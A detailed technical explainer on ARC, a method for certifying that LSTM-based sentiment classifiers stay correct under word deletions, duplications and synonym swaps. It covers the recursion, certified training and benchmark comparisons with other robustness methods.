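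The result is one box for the forward state and one for the backward state, and here too the method loses the connection between them. Suppose both halves use the toy cell on "to the movie", and the only permitted edit is the substitution:

| Text | Forward state | Backward state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the movie | 1.100 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| to the film | 1.300 | 0.550 | 0.750 |
| to the movies | 1.000 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

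If the last layer uses the difference between the forward and backward states, the true range of that difference is [0.525, 0.750]. Subtracting the boxes [1.000, 1.300] and [0.475, 0.550] gives the wider range [0.450, 0.825]. The lower end combines the forward state for "movies" with the backward state for "film", as if the network had read a different text in each direction.

### Networks that use every intermediate state

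Some recurrent classifiers use the states at all positions, not only the final one. The Bi-LSTM of Jia and colleagues averages these states, and other networks use attention, which weights some positions more than others. Certifying such classifiers requires a box for every position $i$ that contains all states a permitted text can produce there.

Collecting all the sets $H^{S'}_{i,j}$ for a given position $i$ can miss some of the states the network can reach there. Suppose the text is "to the" and a rule swaps two adjacent words. At the first position, the network can be in the state after "to" or, if the swap happens, the state after "the". With the toy embeddings, these states are 0.2 and 0.1. But the recursion processes the replacement "the to" in one step and stores only the state at its end. The only set with $i = 1$ contains 0.2 but not 0.1, so a box built from it for the first position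 would leave out a reachable state, and a certificate based on that box could be wrong.

The remedy is to store the states inside a replacement as well. With $z_{1:l}$ for the first $l$ words of a replacement $z$, one can define

$$G^{S'}_{i,j} = H^{S'}_{i,j} \,\cup\, \bigcup_k \bigcup_{1 \le l < t_k} \{\text{LSTM}(z_{1:l}, h) : z \in f_k(u),\; h \in H^{S'_{k\downarrow}}_{i-l,\,j-s_k}\}.$$

For the swap, $l = 1$ gives the missing state after "the". Every state at position $i$ is either in some $H$, if it comes at the end of an edit or an untouched word, or in the second part, if it falls inside a replacement. The union of $G^{S'}_{i,j}$ over all $j$ and $S'$ therefore contains every state at position $i$.

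In the ARC paper and Zhang's thesis, this formula has $G$ in place of $H$ on the right-hand side, so the whole recursion runs on $G$. Taken literally, that version continues from the unfinished swap in "to the movie", reads "movie" after "the", and adds a state for "the movie", a text that no adjacent swap can produce. The extra state only loosens the bounds. But the formula also has no term for replacements of length zero, so it drops every text with a deletion, which would make certificates unsound. An example in the thesis does include the states after a deletion, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the method.

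For most word-level edits, the extra states make no difference. A synonym swap outputs one word and a deletion outputs none, so neither has an intermediate state. A duplication, or an insertion that returns $w\,v$, has one, but it is the same state the network would reach if the word had stayed unedited. The extra states matter for adjacent swaps and for phrase rules, such as the one that turns "this is" into "it 's". Tracking them multiplies the bound on the number of steps by at most the length of the longest replacement.

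A box for each position still allows some impossible combinations. With a budget of one substitution, the box for the first position covers texts in which the first word has changed, and the box for the second covers texts in which the second word has changed instead. An average over the boxes can combine a state from one of these texts with a state from another, though no single permitted text produces both. Deletions also complicate the average because a shorter text has fewer states.

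### Splitting the budget over a tree

Tree-LSTMs follow a sentence's grammatical tree instead of its word order. They compute a state for each word and then merge the states of neighbouring parts until they reach the root.

Here, common beginnings no longer help, but common subtrees do. ARC stores a set $H^{S'}_v$ for each node $v$, which contains the possible states of the part of the sentence below $v$ after exactly the edits in $S'$. If $v$ has two children $v_1$ and $v_2$, those edits can fall on either side, so ARC considers every way to split them:

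$$H^{S'}_v = \bigcup_{S''} \{\text{TreeLSTM}(h, g) : h \in H^{S''}_{v_1},\; g \in H^{S' - S''}_{v_2}\},$$

where $S''$ runs over every possible share for the left child. Two deletions and two substitutions, for example, allow nine splits. Because ARC has to go through the splits for each $S'$, the product of the budgets enters the cost twice, as a square, while the cost still grows linearly with the size of the tree.

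A substitution replaces the word at a leaf of the tree. A duplication replaces the leaf with a node whose two children are copies of it, so the node's state is $\text{TreeLSTM}(h, h)$, where $h$ is the state of the original leaf.

Deletion is more complicated, because the deleted word's sibling moves up to take the place of their parent. Suppose the tree for "to the movie" joins "the" and "movie" first and then adds "to". If the edit deletes "the", the root merges "to" directly with "movie". If it deletes "to", the root's state is the state of "the movie". Several deletions can remove a whole subtree if it contains only stop words and the budget allows deleting them all. ARC then passes on the sibling's state with the remaining edits, along with the results of ordinary merging.

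The interval version again replaces sets with boxes. The tree extension is less general than the original recursion because Zhang and colleagues give rules only for these three edits. An adjacent swap can involve two words in different subtrees, which no rule covers.

### Substitutions as a special case

A year before ARC, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, used a similar recursion for substitutions. Their software encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its inputs. For a text of $m$ words, the lower function has the form

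$$b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} W_i\, e(w_i),$$

where $e(w_i)$ is the embedding of the word at position $i$ and $W_i$ holds the weights for that position. It remains to find the substitutions, up to $\delta$ of them, that make this sum smallest.

Let $g_{i,q}$ be the smallest value of $b$ plus the first $i$ terms when exactly $q$ words have changed. The last of these words is either the original or a substitute, so

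$$g_{i,q} = \min\Big(g_{i-1,q} + W_i\, e(x_i),\;\; g_{i-1,q-1} + \min_{w' \in f(x_i)} W_i\, e(w')\Big).$$

The smallest $g_{m,q}$ with $q \le \delta$ is the lower bound, and the upper bound works the same way with maxima.

Now restrict ARC to a single substitution rule. Since $s = t = 1$, the two positions $i$ and $j$ are always equal, and $S'$ is just the number $q$ of substitutions so far. ARC's recursion shrinks to

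$$H^{q}_{i} = \{\text{LSTM}(x_i, h) : h \in H^{q}_{i-1}\} \,\cup\, \{\text{LSTM}(w', h) : w' \in f(x_i),\; h \in H^{q-1}_{i-1}\}.$$

Replacing the LSTM step with the addition of a term, and the union with the minimum, gives the formula of Xu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe that earlier method as a special case of ARC.

That comparison is correct about how the methods keep track of the texts, but they compute different things. ARC stores a box of hidden states, whereas Xu and colleagues' method stores one number for each output bound. In their method, each word contributes its own term to the sum, so taking the minimum loses no precision, and any looseness comes from the linear functions. ARC's bounds are not necessarily as tight as theirs.

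The toy network shows why the linear version stops at substitutions. Written out for three words, its final state is

$$0.25\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + x_3.$$

With one substitution for "movie", Xu and colleagues' recursion gives a range from 1.0 to 1.3, the same as ARC. But deleting "the" makes "to" the second-last word, which changes its weight from 0.25 to 0.5. Their recursion can't account for this because it computes weights for fixed positions.

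Xu and colleagues tested their method on SST2 with up to six substitutions. The linear functions rely on preliminary bounds for the values inside the network, and for LSTMs the interval bounds did not depend on the budget. One LSTM, trained with interval bounds, therefore had the same certified accuracy of 78.2% for every budget from one to six. A second LSTM was trained with linear bounds for one substitution. Its certified accuracy fell from 77.3% for one substitution to 72.0% for six, and was lower than the first LSTM's even for one substitution. On a normally trained LSTM, no variant certified more than 0.6% of the test sentences.

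The linear bounds helped much more on a normally trained transformer with one layer. The tightest variant certified 65.0% of the sentences for one substitution and 38.7% for six, compared with 0.6% with interval bounds. But transformers trained with interval bounds reached about 77% for every budget from one to six. For substitutions, the tighter bounds therefore made up for only part of the lack of special training on the transformer, and for none of it on the LSTM.

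Not all later certificates for LSTMs cover as wide a range of edits as ARC. *S-GBT*, for example, which uses second derivatives of the LSTM's state, covers only word substitutions.

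## Training with ARC and what it certifies

ARC proves very little about an LSTM trained in the ordinary way. Zhang and colleagues trained one on SST2 and allowed up to two stop-word deletions and two synonym swaps. The network classified 68.9% of the test sentences correctly under every allowed edit, but ARC certified only 4.6%. The network was fairly robust, but ARC's intervals were too loose to prove it. To get useful certificates, Zhang and colleagues included ARC's bound in training.

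### Training the bound down

For each training text, ARC computes a box that contains all possible final states, and the last layer turns this box into an upper bound $u(x, y)$ on the worst-case loss. As in the earlier methods, training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this bound, $(1-\lambda)\,L(x,y) + \lambda\,u(x,y)$. The interval steps and joins in ARC's recursion use only arithmetic, minima and maxima, so gradients can pass through all of it and training can lower the bound directly.

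A small example shows why this is necessary even for a network that is already robust. Suppose the state has two coordinates, and each step computes (leaving out the new word)

$$a' = 0.6a - 0.8b, \qquad b' = 0.8a + 0.6b.$$

This is a rotation, so two states stay the same distance apart. But the box that interval arithmetic computes around them grows. If each coordinate can initially vary by $\pm r$, the bounds widen to $\pm 1.4r$ after one step and more than $\pm 800r$ after 20. Halving all four weights changes the factor from 1.4 to 0.7, and the box shrinks to less than a thousandth of its original size in 20 steps.

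That network is much easier to certify, but each step now halves the real differences between states, so the first words of a sentence soon have almost no influence on the prediction. Certified training has to keep the boxes small without losing too much information about earlier words. Jia and colleagues found on artificial data that LSTMs trained with interval bounds could still learn connections between distant words, so this is possible at least in simple cases.

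Starting with the full bound makes training harder, so Zhang and colleagues introduce it gradually. They raise two settings from zero: the weight $\lambda$ and a radius $\varepsilon$ that controls how far the synonym intervals extend from the original word. If "movie" is at 0.1 and "film" is at 0.15, a fifth of the full radius gives the interval [0.1, 0.11] instead of [0.1, 0.15]. On SST2, both settings rise for 16 passes over the training data and stay at their maximum for another eight. On IMDB, they rise for 20 passes and stay at their maximum for another ten. If the specification contains only deletions and duplications, there is no synonym interval to widen, so only $\lambda$ rises.

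The radius seems to matter more than the weight. When Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network with the full intervals from the start, its certified accuracy fell by five points, but keeping the weight fixed did no harm.

Zhang and colleagues tried final values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1.0 for LSTMs and Bi-LSTMs on SST2. They fixed the value at 0.8 for the experiments that permit only substitutions. For Tree-LSTMs they used values between 0.05 and 0.10, so the ordinary loss kept most of the weight.

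Certified training also takes longer than ordinary training. Each pass took Jia and colleagues two to four times as long. ARC needs even more computation because, with two transformations and a budget of two for each, it must track up to nine boxes at every word of the original text.

### Results on single sentences

The table gives ordinary, certified and exhaustive accuracy on SST2 in per cent, with a budget of two for each transformation. The figures come from Zhang's thesis, which corrects some of the ARC paper's figures. "Random" means training with randomly edited texts, and "HotFlip" means training with texts that the attack found.

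| Edits | Training | LSTM ordinary | LSTM certified | LSTM exhaustive | Bi-LSTM ordinary | Bi-LSTM certified | Bi-LSTM exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete, synonym | Normal | 84.6 | 4.6 | 68.9 | 83.0 | 8.2 | 68.0 |
| | Random | 84.0 | 5.5 | 74.4 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 72.9 |
| | HotFlip | 84.0 | 4.3 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 9.2 | 73.4 |
| | ARC | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.0 | 83.5 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| duplicate, synonym | Normal | 84.6 | 0.6 | 55.1 | 83.0 | 2.1 | 56.1 |
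| | Random | 84.7 | 0.4 | 61.5 | 83.5 | 1.3 | 59.1 |
| | HotFlip | 82.5 | 0.0 | 62.0 | 82.8 | 0.1 | 55.5 |
| | ARC | 80.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 80.2 | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| delete, duplicate | Normal | 84.6 | 1.2 | 65.2 | 83.0 | 6.4 | 65.5 |
| | Random | 84.5 | 0.4 | 68.3 | 84.6 | 4.6 | 68.6 |
| | HotFlip | 84.4 | 0.0 | 68.7 | 83.5 | 0.0 | 55.7 |
| | ARC | 82.6 | 69.4 | 74.6 | 82.6 | 66.2 | 71.8 |

Without ARC training, certified accuracy never reaches 10%, even though exhaustive accuracy is always above 55%. With it, certified accuracy is between 58.7% and 72.5%. (Tree-LSTMs also became more robust, but ARC certified far fewer of their predictions.)

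For deletions and synonyms, the ARC-trained LSTM's exhaustive accuracy is 5.5 points below its ordinary accuracy, because some sentences it classifies correctly have an edit that makes its prediction wrong. Its certified accuracy is another 4.5 points lower, because for about 82 of the 1,821 test sentences the prediction is always correct but ARC cannot prove it. For duplications and synonyms, the two gaps are 16.2 and 5.3 points. The certificates are therefore nearly as tight as for deletions and synonyms, and most of the drop in certified accuracy between the two sets comes from the network being less robust.

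ARC training also gives the highest exhaustive accuracy for every specification and both architectures. Under the HotFlip attack, however, the HotFlip-trained network scores higher than the ARC-trained one in all six comparisons, so an evaluation based on attacks would have suggested the opposite. With duplications and synonyms, for example, the HotFlip-trained LSTM scores 75.9% under attack and the ARC-trained LSTM scores 70.0%, but their exhaustive accuracies are 62.0% and 64.0%.

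Two of the Bi-LSTMs were less robust after training against the HotFlip attack than after normal training. With duplications and synonyms, the HotFlip-trained network is only 0.6 points behind in exhaustive accuracy. With deletions and duplications, it scores 79.1% under attack but has an exhaustive accuracy of 55.7%, almost ten points below the normally trained network. A sentence passed the attack test only if the classifier was right on the original and on all five of HotFlip's top candidates, which is stricter than testing a single attack.

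Training with ARC moderately reduces ordinary accuracy compared with normal training. The LSTM loses 2.0 to 4.4 points. The Bi-LSTM loses 2.8 points for duplications and synonyms, 0.4 for deletions and duplications, and nothing for deletions and synonyms.

### The corrected figure for duplication

The ARC paper reports a certified accuracy of 55.4% for the LSTM under duplications and synonyms, but the corrected code gives 58.7%. Zhang traces the difference to the error in the original code, which allowed some texts with three duplications when the budget was two. ARC therefore had to prove robustness to more texts than the specification included, and it failed on about 60 sentences that it could certify after the fix. The correction reduced the gap between exhaustive and certified accuracy from 8.6 points to 5.3, so the error accounted for more than a third of the original gap.

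Ordinary and exhaustive accuracy did not change, which suggests that Zhang recomputed the certificates for the same trained network. If so, that network was probably trained against the oversized set too, and retraining it might change the results further. The correction covers only the LSTM with duplications and synonyms. The other results involving duplication are unchanged from the paper and may be slightly too low if they came from the same code.

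### Results for the film-review specification

The specification $S_{\text{review}}$ permits up to six edits: two synonym swaps, two phrase replacements, one deletion of "one of" and one repeated punctuation mark. For the experiments above, Zhang and colleagues wrote fast versions of ARC for the three standard edits. For $S_{\text{review}}$, they used a general version that accepts any transformation a user defines.

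| Training (LSTM, SST2) | Ordinary (%) | HotFlip (%) | Exhaustive (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.9 | 72.4 | 71.0 | 21.0 |
| Random | 79.2 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 30.5 |
| HotFlip | 79.6 | 74.3 | 72.9 | 34.5 |
| ARC | 82.3 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 74.2 |

Although this specification permits the most edits, it has the highest certified accuracy of the four and the smallest gap to exhaustive accuracy, 2.9 points. This is probably because four of the six edits require a particular phrase or punctuation mark. Many sentences contain none of these, so only the two synonym swaps can apply. This would also explain why ARC can certify 21.0% of the sentences even for the normally trained network.

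### ARC and A3T

Zhang and colleagues also compared their LSTMs with the convolutional networks from A3T. In exhaustive accuracy, the ARC-trained LSTM is ahead of A3T (HotFlip) by 6.8 points for deletions and synonyms and by 6.3 for duplications and synonyms. It also comes with certificates, which A3T cannot provide. But the comparison changes both the architecture and the training method, and the normally trained networks already differ:

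| Network | Training | Exhaustive, delete and synonym (%) | Exhaustive, duplicate and synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Normal | 64.4 | 47.9 |
| Convolutional | A3T (HotFlip) | 70.2 | 57.7 |
| Convolutional | A3T (search) | 71.2 | 62.7 |
| LSTM | Normal | 68.9 | 55.1 |
| LSTM | ARC | 77.0 | 64.0 |

Before any robust training, the LSTM is ahead of the convolutional network by 4.5 points on one specification and 7.2 on the other. A3T (search) is a stronger baseline than A3T (HotFlip), and ARC's lead over it is 5.8 and 1.3 points. For duplications and synonyms, A3T (search) improves its convolutional network by 14.8 points, while ARC improves its LSTM by 8.9. These results do not show that ARC is the better training method for duplications.

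Another experiment avoids the problem by using LSTMs throughout. It applies the idea behind A3T to ARC, using ARC's bound for one of the two transformations during training and exhaustive search for the other. Unlike A3T's convex hull, ARC's bound can also cover deletions and duplications. The table shows the results from Zhang's thesis.

| Specification | Edits covered by the bound in training | Ordinary (%) | Certified (%) | Exhaustive (%) |
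|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete, synonym | deletions | 83.2 | 15.1 | 68.6 |
| | synonyms | 81.4 | 71.1 | 75.8 |
| | both (ARC) | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| duplicate, synonym | duplications | 82.6 | 16.8 | 66.7 |
| | synonyms | 83.0 | 54.2 | 65.4 |
| | both (ARC) | 80.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 |

Covering both transformations gives the most certificates on each specification, but a network that is easier to certify can be less robust. For duplications, covering both gives the least robust network, 2.7 points behind the one trained with a bound on duplications and a search over synonyms.

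The synonyms matter most for certification. When training only searches through them, certified accuracy falls to 15.1% and 16.8%, because the final certificate still has to cover each set of synonyms with an interval and the network was not trained to keep the effects of those intervals small. Leaving deletions to the search lowers certified accuracy by just 1.4 points.

### Comparisons on substitutions alone

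Most earlier methods covered only substitutions, so Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with them on that narrower task. On IMDB, they trained one Bi-LSTM with ARC for a single synonym swap and another for two. Each competing method trained one network for swaps at every word at once. Zhang and colleagues used ARC to compute the certified accuracy of every network.

| Training | Ordinary, 1 swap (%) | Ordinary, 2 swaps (%) | Exhaustive, 1 swap (%) | Exhaustive, 2 swaps (%) | Certified, 1 swap (%) | Certified, 2 swaps (%) |
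|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 76.8 | 76.8 | 71.0 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 64.8 |
| ASCC | 82.8 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ARC | 87.7 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 71.0 |

This test puts the method of Jia and colleagues, which trains for unlimited swaps, at a disadvantage. Suppose a review has 50 replaceable words, and the worst replacement for each lowers the correct label's score by 0.1. The correct label then needs a lead of more than 0.2 if only two words can change, but more than 5 if all 50 can. Training for unlimited swaps therefore has to make the network much less sensitive to each word, even where the difference between two similar words is useful.

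The network's ordinary accuracy of 76.8% reflects this tradeoff. It is below the ARC-trained network's certified accuracy for one swap, so even perfect robustness and perfect certificates could not have closed the gap. Jia and colleagues' guarantee, however, covers every combination of swaps in a review. Their LSTM reached a certified accuracy of 63.0% against all these combinations, and Zhang and colleagues give no corresponding figure for ARC-trained networks.

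The disadvantage may be smaller on short texts. On SST2, the LSTM of Xu and colleagues, whose interval bounds also ignored the budget, had a certified accuracy of 78.2% for up to six swaps. ARC's result for three swaps is 73.3%, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

ASCC, short for adversarial sparse convex combination, comes from Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. For each word, it considers all weighted averages of the embeddings of the word and its permitted replacements,

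$$\hat v = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

and uses gradients to find the weights that do the most damage. A penalty favours weights concentrated on a single word, because most averages do not correspond to any real word. The network then trains to give similar predictions for the original embeddings and the damaging ones. Since the search can miss the worst point, ASCC produces no proof, and ARC could not certify any of its network's predictions.

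With two swaps, ASCC has the higher exhaustive accuracy, 80.8% against 78.2% for ARC. The ASCC network's exhaustive accuracy is 2.0 points below its ordinary accuracy, compared with 8.1 points for the ARC network. ARC is ahead by 1.1 points with one swap because its network has a higher ordinary accuracy. These results favour ASCC for users who need robustness to two or more swaps and don't need a proof.

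ASCC normally adjusts the word embeddings during training, but Zhang and colleagues kept them fixed, so it might have done even better with its usual settings. Dong and colleagues attribute part of the method's effect to the adjusted embeddings. An LSTM that started from them and trained without any other defence reached 73.4% accuracy on IMDB under a genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an undefended LSTM.

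The comparison with Huang and colleagues is more even in one respect, because they trained their network for the same budget used in the test, three synonym swaps on SST2. Zhang and colleagues quoted the network's results from the original paper instead of rerunning it.

| Network | Ordinary (%) | HotFlip (%) | Certified (%) | Exhaustive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Huang and colleagues | 81.7 | 77.2 | 44.5 | 76.5 |
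| LSTM, ARC | 83.3 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 77.9 |

The two networks are almost equally robust, but ARC certifies 28.8 points more. One probable reason is that ARC counts the swaps through the whole sentence, whereas Huang and colleagues, like A3T, use the swap budget only in the first layer. The architectures also differ, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain comes from the counting.

(Zhang and colleagues ran further comparisons with POPQORN, an earlier certification method for recurrent networks, and SAFER, which gives probabilistic certificates.)

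### Later use and untested cases

Zhang and colleagues published ARC's code with the paper in November 2021 and also released their training scripts and trained models. As of 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments. The known correction came from Zhang, who also built on ARC to certify a type of transformer.

Some later work criticises ARC without running it. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) states that ARC is effective only up to two substitutions and that its performance drops significantly beyond that. The result for three swaps on SST2 contradicts this, at least for short sentences. *S-GBT*, which Bouri and Saoud wrote with Erradi a year later, makes the weaker claim that ARC becomes less effective as substitutions increase.

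Bouri and Saoud limit how strongly a network's output can react to each input number. If $M_{ij}$ is an upper bound on the size of the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, then changing the inputs by $d_j$ changes that output by at most

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|d_j|.$$

Their training keeps the sum of all $M_{ij}$ small. This takes 25 seconds per pass on IMDB with a Bi-LSTM, compared with almost five minutes for training with interval bounds. The 84.3% they report as "certified robust accuracy" is the network's accuracy under an attack that searches for harmful substitutions. Substitutions that the attack misses might still fool the network, so the figure is not comparable with ARC's certified accuracies.

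The reported improvement in *S-GBT* has a similar problem. Its Bi-LSTM scores 92.4% under the same attack, higher than its ordinary accuracy of 88.4%. This is possible because the test includes only reviews that the network classified correctly before the attack. As a share of all reviews, the result would be about 82%. The 84.3% from the earlier paper, which *S-GBT* uses as its baseline, seems to come from reviews sampled without that filter, so the new method may not be an improvement.

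Several kinds of edit and text remain untested with ARC. The recursion can handle swaps of adjacent words, but the ARC paper gives them only as an example and does not test them. The experiments insert only repeats of a word or punctuation mark already in the text, so there are no results for inserting new words, whether from a short list or the whole vocabulary.

All three datasets in the ARC experiments, SST, SST2 and IMDB, are collections of film reviews. Zhang and colleagues allowed only synonym swaps on the long IMDB reviews and tested deletions and duplications only on single sentences. An LSTM's bounds can loosen with every word it reads, so certified accuracy for deletions and duplications might be much lower on texts of several hundred words.

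## What decides whether a transformation set can be certified

A text can lack a certificate because the computation is too large to finish, because the bounds are too loose to prove that the classifier is robust even when it is, or because the classifier gets a permitted text wrong. The remedy depends on the cause, so a faster algorithm won't help if the classifier makes such an error.

When ARC finishes without a certificate, checking every permitted text shows whether the classifier is fragile or the bounds are too loose. If there are too many texts to check and an attack finds no text that changes the prediction, the cause remains unknown.

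For a whole test set, exhaustive accuracy separates real errors from loose bounds:

$$\text{ordinary} - \text{certified} = \underbrace{(\text{ordinary} - \text{exhaustive})}_{\text{real errors}} + \underbrace{(\text{exhaustive} - \text{certified})}_{\text{loose bounds}}.$$

The table splits the results from Zhang's thesis in this way. Every budget is two, except in the film-review specification.

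| Network | Training | Edits | Ordinary (%) | Lost to real errors | Lost to loose bounds | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Normal | delete, synonym | 84.6 | 15.7 | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| LSTM | ARC | delete, synonym | 82.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 72.5 |
| LSTM | ARC | duplicate, synonym | 80.2 | 16.2 | 5.3 | 58.7 |
| LSTM | ARC | delete, duplicate | 82.6 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 69.4 |
| LSTM | ARC | film-review rules | 82.3 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 74.2 |
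| Tree-LSTM | Normal | delete, synonym | 50.3 | 16.5 | 29.7 | 4.1 |
| Tree-LSTM | Normal | duplicate, synonym | 50.3 | 32.4 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Tree-LSTM | ARC | delete, synonym | 46.4 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 30.9 |
| Tree-LSTM | ARC | duplicate, synonym | 46.1 | 8.5 | 20.5 | 17.1 |
| Tree-LSTM | ARC | delete, duplicate | 46.5 | 6.5 | 20.8 | 19.2 |

For the normally trained LSTM, loose bounds account for most of the loss in certified accuracy. After ARC training, real errors account for more of this loss than loose bounds do for every specification, and ARC certifies more than 90% of the robust predictions.

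On Tree-LSTMs, loose bounds remain the larger problem even after ARC training. With duplications and synonyms, training raises exhaustive accuracy from 17.9% to 37.6%, but ARC certifies fewer than half of those robust predictions. One likely reason is that Tree-LSTM training gave the bound a much smaller weight and so did less to keep the boxes small. The Tree-LSTMs also classified text into five sentiment labels instead of two, so the correct label's score had to stay above four others. The experiments changed the architecture, the dataset and the training weight together, so they don't isolate the effect of each.

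### How much work ARC does

ARC keeps at most one non-empty set of states for each number of original words read and each combination of edit counts, so a text of $L$ words needs about $L\prod_i(\delta_i+1)$ sets. To compute one set, ARC takes one LSTM step for the case in which the last word is untouched, and $t_k$ steps for each transformation $T_k$ whose output has $t_k$ words. With $n$ transformations, the total is at most

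$$L\,\Big(1+\sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k\Big)\prod_{i=1}^{n}(\delta_i+1)$$

interval steps.

Zhang and colleagues give the complexity as $O(L \cdot n \cdot \prod_i \delta_i)$. This is correct if the number of transformation types is fixed, because $\delta_i + 1$ is never more than twice $\delta_i$. But each new type can add another factor of two, which the formula omits. The film-review specification has budgets of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, whose product is only 2, but ARC has to distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 combinations of counts. With twenty phrase rules, each with a budget of 1, the product would be 1, but there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

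Most texts need far fewer than 48 combinations. A sentence without any of the phrases or punctuation marks in the film-review rules can only have zero, one or two synonym swaps, so only 3 combinations remain. Users can also merge rules that have the same match and output lengths. If all twenty phrase rules replace two words with two words, a single rule with a budget of 20 covers everything they permit and needs only 21 counts. The merged rule also permits texts that the original rules did not, such as one produced by applying the same rule twice, so certificates are harder to obtain but remain valid.

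Raising budgets is much cheaper for ARC than for enumeration. In the earlier example of a 20-word sentence with stop-word deletions and synonym swaps, raising both budgets from two to four multiplies the number of texts by 30:

| Budgets | Permitted texts | LSTM steps to check them all | Combinations of counts | ARC's interval steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2,072 | 37,856 | 9 | 360 |
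| 4, 4 | 62,918 | 1,060,728 | 25 | 1,000 |

An interval step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, so at the larger budgets ARC needs roughly 500 times less computation than enumeration.

Removing the budgets would reduce the computation further. With any number of edits allowed, ARC would not need to count them and could use one box for each number of original words read. The 20-word sentence would then have 262,144 permitted texts but need only about 40 interval steps. The amount of computation therefore depends on how many edit counts ARC has to track separately, and only indirectly on the number of texts. However, the bounds would be looser, because each box would cover texts with few edits as well as texts with many.

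### Long lists and wide windows

The number of replacements a rule offers hardly affects the number of LSTM steps, because ARC draws one box around all of them. For a rule that inserts any of 50,000 vocabulary words, a program could compute the box once and reuse it at every position. But the box would be far too large. Suppose embeddings have 300 coordinates, and each of 300 words has a 1 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Each word's coordinates sum to 1, but the smallest box around the words also contains the point with a 1 in every coordinate, where the sum is 300.

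Wide windows cause a similar problem. A rule that returns every order of $w$ neighbouring words adds only $w$ interval steps to each set. But any of the $w$ words can stand at each position, so the boxes cover $w^w$ sequences, including ones that repeat a word. That is 27 sequences instead of 6 real orders for three words, and 10 billion instead of about 3.6 million for ten. Processing each order separately would exclude the impossible sequences, but it would take over 36 million steps for a single ten-word window.

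For Tree-LSTMs, budgets cost more, because ARC has to consider every way to divide the edits between a node's two children. Adding up the divisions for all combinations of counts gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(\delta_i+1)(\delta_i+2)}{2}$$

merges at each inner node. With two transformations, this is 36 for budgets of two and 225 for budgets of four. A 20-word sentence whose tree always joins two parts has 19 inner nodes, so it needs at most 684 or 4,275 merges. Both numbers are manageable, so cost does not explain the low certified accuracy of the Tree-LSTMs.

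### Raising the budget from one to five

Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM for up to two duplications and two synonym swaps, then tested it with budgets from one to five for each edit. Its ordinary accuracy was 80.2%.

| Budget for each edit | Combinations of counts | HotFlip accuracy (%) | Exhaustive accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 63.7 |
| 2 | 9 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
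| 3 | 16 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 67.9 | not computed | 45.0 |
| 5 | 36 | 67.6 | not computed | 41.7 |

With budgets of five, the largest perturbation space in the test set had about 10¹⁰ texts, and ARC still certified 41.7% of the sentences. Enumeration was no longer feasible at budgets of four and five, but ARC took 3.6 minutes on average to check the whole test set on one graphics processor.

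As the budgets rise from one to three, the loss from real errors grows from 12.9 to 18.3 points, and the loss from loose bounds grows from 3.6 to 12.4. The loss from loose bounds grows faster, perhaps partly because training had kept the boxes small for only two edits of each type. Exhaustive accuracy can't rise when more edits are allowed, so at a budget of five it is between 41.7% and 61.9%. Real errors then account for at least 18.3 of the 38.5 points between ordinary and certified accuracy, and loose bounds for at most 20.2.

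These certified accuracies are probably too low, because they predate Zhang's 2024 correction to the duplication code. Zhang gives a corrected figure, 58.7%, only for a budget of two, so looseness may grow less than the table indicates.

The same budgets also affect which edits training has to bound. In experiments that applied A3T's idea to ARC, searching over deletions during training instead of bounding them lowered certified accuracy by 1.4 points at a budget of two and by only slightly more, 2.3 points, at a budget of three.

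Leaving duplications to the search lowered certified accuracy by 1.3 points at a budget of one and by 9.8 points at a budget of three, from 49.5% to 39.7%. The figures for duplications at these budgets are also uncorrected. The network trained with a bound on synonyms alone was slightly more robust at a budget of three, with an exhaustive accuracy of 62.7% against 61.9%, so looser bounds explain the whole loss. One possible reason for the difference from deletions is that a duplication can apply to any word and adds an LSTM step, whereas a deletion applies only to stop words and removes a step.

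### POPQORN and networks without special training

POPQORN, an earlier method for recurrent networks, encloses each nonlinear function in the network between two linear functions instead of using intervals. This lets it track how different quantities depend on the same input. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ARC on the first 100 sentences of SST2, allowing up to three synonym swaps.

| Network | Certified by ARC (%) | Certified by POPQORN (%) | POPQORN crashed (%) |
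|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ARC training | 67 | 22 | 45 |
| LSTM, normal training | 5 | 28 | 1 |

ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN took 12.7 minutes. At those speeds, the full SST2 test set would take ARC about five minutes and POPQORN 16 days.

POPQORN's crashes make the result for the ARC-trained network hard to interpret. Even if POPQORN had certified every sentence on which it crashed, it would only have matched ARC's 67%. POPQORN was also at a disadvantage because it can certify only a ball around each embedding. Zhang and colleagues made the ball large enough to reach the most distant synonym, so it also covered directions in which no synonym lies.

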